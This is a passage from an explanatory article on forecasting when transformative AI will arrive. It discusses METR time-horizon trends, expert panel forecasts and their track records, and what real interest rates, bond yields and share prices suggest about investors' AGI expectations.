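The panel's short-term forecasts have already proved too cautious. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Experts also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. If Astra's horizon is now five hours and the longest horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will pass eight hours early next year.

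This is a reason to bring the distant dates forward, but nobody can say by how much. Someone might expect rapid progress in programming and still think law, teaching or management will take decades. The experts have changed their views only slightly. On a ten-level scale of how important AI will be by 2040, the average rating among experts who answered twice rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months.

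Forecasters who work on AI timelines full-time have changed their minds more often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how three of them, all from the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025, and how two moved them earlier again in 2026. Frequent changes are reasonable if the evidence changed, but they suggest that a date from any one month deserves little weight.

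Nobody knows much about the accuracy of forecasts made decades ahead. Measuring it would take many old forecasts with clear criteria and probabilities, and few exist for AI. Simon's prediction from 1960 had neither, so people could still argue after the deadline about whether it had come true. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a government forecasting tournament. Researchers found that they kept doing well on geopolitical questions for several years, but that is only weak evidence that they can predict AI in 2047.

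Even predictions for the next 12 months often fail. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That hit rate isn't necessarily bad, since a forecaster can reach 100% by predicting only near-certain events. The forecasts were given without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the misses came from poor judgment or from predicting unlikely events.

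### What interest rates can show

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might reflect more honest forecasts than surveys do. In 2023, Halperin and his co-authors used real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation, to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades.

If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Companies also want to borrow to invest in the new opportunities. With less saving and more borrowing, interest rates rise. Roytburg reports Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. Altman and Amodei have spoken of AI raising growth to 5% or 10% a year or more. If investors believed the higher figure, real rates would be near 10%.

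The yields on inflation-protected US government bonds show real interest rates. A promise of $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, is worth $82 today at a real rate of 2% but $39 at 10%. An investor who was sure that explosive growth was coming could borrow such bonds, sell them and later buy them back for less than half the price. If enough investors did this, the price would fall now, before anyone had built AGI.

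Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of the rise to AI companies' enormous spending on data centres, but he says rates are nowhere near what explosive growth would imply. In a survey he helped to run, most groups expected AI to add about half a point to annual growth, which would raise rates by only about as much. Other causes have moved rates by much more. The method can therefore show that investors don't expect growth of 10%, but it can hardly distinguish half a point of extra growth from a whole point.

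Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around the releases of important new AI models, and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin says this would suggest that the market "on average has been disappointed", which can happen even when a model is excellent if investors expected a better one.

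Halperin himself says that fear of AI might also lower yields, by making investors sell shares and buy government bonds. In that case, the fall could mean that investors were impressed and alarmed. Yields change by a tenth of a point for many ordinary reasons, so the pattern is meaningful only as an average over many releases.

Share prices are a worse guide, because a share's value depends on more than growth. A simple formula for it is:

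share price = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − profit growth)

Good news about AI can lower a company's share price. The price depends partly on the discount rate, which is the yearly return that investors demand. With a profit of $10 per share, a discount rate of 8% and profit growth of 3%, the share is worth 10 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $200. If AI adds five percentage points to growth across the economy, and so to the discount rate, but competition limits the company's extra profit growth to three points, the price becomes 10 ÷ (0.13 − 0.06), or about $143, a fall of 29%.

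Competition could easily have this effect. Halperin thinks OpenAI and Anthropic might end up like the taxi apps Uber and Lyft, which make money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple. On the first trading day after Huang's September declaration, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%. Someone could have cited either change as evidence of what investors thought about AGI.

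A believer in early AGI can reply that investors are simply wrong. Halperin says that the market reflects the views of the general public more than those of AI enthusiasts online, and the public may not have noticed how quickly time horizons are growing. An investor who has noticed can't easily correct the price alone. Betting against bonds is expensive to keep up for years, and a recession could lower rates and ruin the investor before AGI arrived. (Someone who made this bet in 2021 would have profited, but partly for reasons unrelated to AI.)

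Low rates are also compatible with many forecasts of AGI. A ten-year bond bought today matures in 2036, so its yield should hardly change if investors expect AGI in 2050. Even an early AGI might raise growth slowly if businesses take decades to reorganise around it, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. An AI could also run thousands of profitable shops without changing national growth enough to noticeably affect bond yields.

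Market prices are therefore evidence of what investors expect, and they test the technology only to the extent that investors know something about it. If long-term real rates rose by several points next year, with no change in inflation or government borrowing to explain it, many people would have changed their minds about AI. But investors would probably have learned most of what they knew from public benchmarks, trials and company accounts, so anyone who had already counted that evidence would risk counting it twice.
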